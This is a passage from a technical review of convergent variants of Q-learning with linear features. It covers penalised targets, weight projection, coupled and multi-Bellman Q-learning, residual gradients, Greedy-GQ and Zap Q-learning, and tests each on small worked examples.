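They show by example that the periodic targets matter. In a problem with two states, two actions and two features, the projected Bellman equation has no solution, but with η = 0.01 the penalised equation has exactly one, and the averaged periodic algorithm converges to it. The averaged algorithm from Lim and Lee's *Regularized Q-Learning* (2024), which applies the ridge penalty without periodic targets, oscillates indefinitely.

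When the original equation has no solution, the strength of the penalty largely determines the answer. In Mehta and Meyn's example with no solution, the weight is about 90 at η = 0.05 and about 20 at η = 0.1. A penalty that is safe for every problem can be far too strong. Yang and colleagues show that η > 2 always suffices if the absolute values of each pair's features sum to at most 1. The two-state example, rescaled to meet this condition, has features ½ and 1. At η = 2, its estimates are about −0.03 and −0.05, while the true values are 1 and 2.

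### What weight projection secures

Projecting the weights onto a fixed ball keeps them bounded for any features and any data, but does not guarantee where they settle. In the two-state example with rewards, the mean path leads away from θ = 1 on both sides. If the algorithm keeps the weight between −R and R, the mean path ends at R from any start above 1 and at −R from any start below 1, so the user's choice of R determines the size of the final weight. Projected TD learning avoids this because its drift condition pulls the weights towards the solution.

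Zhang, Yao and Whiteson need two projections for their proof, each onto a ball. If they projected only the target weights, these could hit the ball's boundary repeatedly, and it is unclear where they would end up. They therefore also project the learned weights onto a slightly smaller ball before moving the target weights towards them. Each update then changes the target weights by at most a constant times their step size, which is slow enough for the learned weights to track them.

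### A two-speed method without the matrix inverse

In 2020, Carvalho, Melo and Santos proposed coupled Q-learning, which also trains two weight vectors at different speeds. The main weights θ follow the usual regression on targets computed from θ̂, while θ̂ follows

θ̂ ← θ̂ + β ( φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀθ − θ̂ )

An ordinary target network would approach θ, but here θ̂ approaches ΦᵀDΦθ. When both have settled,

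θ̂ = ΦᵀD F(Φθ̂)

The projected Bellman equation has an extra factor (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ on the right, which allows refitting to overshoot. Without it, the estimate at each state-action pair z is a linear combination of the targets at all pairs z′, with coefficients φ(z)ᵀφ(z′)d(z′). If feature vectors have length at most 1, the absolute values of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so the map from targets to estimates never expands the maximum norm, and combined with F it is a contraction with factor γ. Carvalho, Melo and Santos prove that both weight vectors converge for any γ below 1.

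Chen and colleagues raise the same objection here. If the features are orthogonal under the data, so that ΦᵀDΦ = σI, then θ̂ = σθ at the limit. Substituting this shows that θ solves the projected Bellman equation for the discount factor σγ. With m features of total squared length at most 1, σ is at most 1/m. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.99 therefore becomes at most 0.099, and with a uniformly sampled table, γ becomes γ/(|S||A|).

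The published error bound reflects this. Besides the usual approximation error, it contains the term

γ(1 − σ) / ( σ(1 − γ)² )

which is about 89,000 for σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 100. On the two-state example with features ½ and 1, coupled Q-learning converges to estimates of about −0.25 and −0.49.

### Several Bellman steps before each fit

Carvalho, Santos and Melo later found a way to restore contraction without changing the discount factor. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) applies the Bellman operator n times before each projection. The target problem stays the same because Q⋆ = F(Q⋆) implies Q⋆ = Fⁿ(Q⋆).

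The operator Fⁿ shrinks maximum-norm distances by γⁿ, while the cost of switching between norms does not depend on n. For two Q-functions Q and Q̄,

‖ΠFⁿ(Q) − ΠFⁿ(Q̄)‖_D ≤ γⁿ‖Q − Q̄‖∞ ≤ γⁿ‖Q − Q̄‖_D / √d_min

For n = 1, this is the earlier limit on how much F can stretch D-weighted distances. For larger n, the combination is a contraction for any features once γⁿ is below √d_min. Contraction in the D-weighted norm also gives a drift condition, so small incremental updates work as well as refitting.

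Carvalho and colleagues prove convergence with probability one for sufficiently large n, but give no convergence rate. They assume independent samples from a fixed distribution that covers every state-action pair, linearly independent features and suitably decaying step sizes. They also show that the limit approaches ΠQ⋆, the best fit to the optimal values, as n grows.

On the two-state example with rewards, the mean update at n = 2 is −0.07(θ − 1), so the weight converges to the correct value of 1. Carvalho and colleagues report that n = 4 was necessary in their simulation with zero rewards and γ = 0.9. The mean update is already stable at n = 2, but with their step size of 0.01 the error takes about 1,000 updates to halve, so their runs may have been too short to show convergence.

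The main drawback is the amount of planning required. Unlike an ordinary n-step return, the target has to consider every action at every intermediate step. This requires a simulator or a learned model, and about |A|ⁿ⁻¹ simulated transitions per update. With two actions and n = 4, an update needs only 14 extra transitions, but with four actions and n = 10 it needs about 350,000. Guaranteeing contraction can require a much larger n. If d_min = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the inequality above requires n = 344, and an update with two actions would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ transitions.

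Random outcomes bias the published target upward because it takes the maximum over sampled returns, whereas Fⁿ takes the maximum over expected returns. For example, if two actions each give a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, both are worth 0, but the larger of two sampled rewards averages 0.5. Removing this bias requires repeated simulations at each step, so the published method estimates Fⁿ correctly only when the simulated steps are deterministic. Carvalho and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026.

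### Residual gradients and double sampling

The remaining methods choose a loss and descend its true gradient, so small steps do not make the loss grow. Baird's residual-gradient method uses the mean squared Bellman error, ‖F(Φθ) − Φθ‖²_D, and updates

θ ← θ + α δ [ φ(s,a) − γφ(s″,a″) ]

where δ is the temporal-difference error, s″ is a next state and a″ is the greedy action there. On the two-state example the mean update is −0.34(θ − 1), which leads to the correct weight.

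If transitions are random, s″ must be a second, independent draw from the same state and action, because the gradient is a product of two averages over next states. Using one draw for both gives the gradient of the average squared temporal-difference error instead. That loss equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, so minimising it also favours estimates that vary little between possible next states.

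The single-draw method can give the wrong values even when they are stored in a table. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 0.45, 1 and 0. The single-draw method converges to 0.45, 0.78 and 0.22, because moving the values of B and C closer together reduces the variance of the target for A. An agent in the real world usually cannot return to A to draw a second next state.

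Even with a simulator, learning can be slow. Raising every estimate by c changes the Bellman error by only (1 − γ)c, so the loss has curvature of order (1 − γ)² in that direction. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.0001, while table-based Q-learning corrects such an error at a rate proportional to 1 − γ, which is 0.01. Mehta and Meyn give an example in which the loss has two local minima. The convergence proof they cite for this method assumes that the features can represent Q⋆ and that the loss has only one stationary point.

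### Greedy-GQ and small gradients

Greedy-GQ, which Maei and colleagues introduced in 2010, avoids the second draw by using a different loss:

J(θ) = ‖ΠF(Φθ) − Φθ‖²_D = g(θ)ᵀ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹g(θ)

It is zero exactly at the solutions of the projected Bellman equation. Where the greedy policy π does not change, half the gradient is A_πᵀu, with u = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹g(θ). This u is the least-squares fit of the temporal-difference errors to the features, so a second set of weights can learn it by regression at a faster speed:

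u ← u + β [ δ − φ(s,a)ᵀu ] φ(s,a)

θ ← θ + α [ δφ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a_θ) φ(s,a)ᵀu ]

Here a_θ is the greedy action in s′. In the second line, the first term is the ordinary Q-learning update, and the second term is a correction that makes the mean update a descent direction. For policy evaluation, *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) adds a penalty to the regression for u. A strong penalty keeps u near zero, so the update stays close to ordinary TD learning, while removing the penalty gives the full correction.

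Greedy-GQ is stable without a drift condition, but Chen and colleagues point out that its finite-time bounds limit only the size of the gradient. The standard argument for a smooth loss shows why. A step of size α lowers the loss by about α times the squared gradient, and noise raises it by an amount of order α². Since the loss cannot fall below zero, summing over T steps with α proportional to 1/√T bounds the average squared gradient at order 1/√T, but this does not establish how low the loss gets.

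The gradient can vanish where the value estimates are poor, for several reasons. In the earlier one-state example with rewards −0.8 and 0.2 and equal sampling, J is zero at both solutions, although only θ = 1 is correct. Greedy-GQ makes the correct solution attracting, but the mean path from any negative start still goes to the incorrect one.

The loss can also have a minimum where the equation has no solution. In Mehta and Meyn's third case, g(θ) has its lowest value, 1.25, at θ = 0, where the greedy policy switches, so J has its minimum there. The slopes on the two sides of that corner have opposite signs, so a weighted average of them is zero, and the point counts as stationary in the generalised sense needed for losses with corners. All the estimates are zero at this point, although the average rewards push the weight up.

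Finally, the loss can be almost flat. In the two-state example with γ = 0.84, the slope of g is 0.02, and a weight off by 10 produces a gradient of about 0.003. A bound on the gradient gives a bound on the weights only if A_π is far from singular. Even an exact solution of the projected equation can be far from Q⋆.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson also combine gradient descent with a target network and a ridge penalty. The target weights fix the policy inside the loss, which makes it convex in the learned weights. Under conditions on the features and the smoothness of the policies, the algorithm converges with probability one, again without a rate. On the two-state example with rewards, its limit is

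θ = 0.016 / (0.016 + η)

which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive η. A penalty added to a loss shrinks the correct weight towards zero, whereas the same penalty added to an outward-pointing mean update reversed its sign.

### Zap Q-learning

Zap Q-learning multiplies each update by a matrix. It estimates A(θ), the matrix of derivatives of the mean update, and follows

dθ/dt = −A(θ)⁻¹ g(θ)

This is Newton's method for solving g(θ) = 0. Along the mean path, g(θ) shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, whether or not A is stable. In the two-state example with rewards, g(θ) = 0.2(θ − 1) and A = 0.2, so θ changes at rate −(θ − 1) and converges to the correct weight. The method solves the original equation, without adding a penalty or changing the discount factor. But it must store an m × m matrix and solve a linear system, so 1,000 features require a million matrix entries as well as the 1,000 weights.

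The exponential decay depends on A being invertible and g being smooth enough along the path. A pseudo-inverse can replace the inverse under mild conditions, but Mehta and Meyn note that nobody has validated those conditions for Q-learning with linear features, although numerical results have been encouraging. Newton's method fails in their third case because the equation has no solution. The path moves towards θ = 0 from both sides and stops there with g(θ) still at 1.25.
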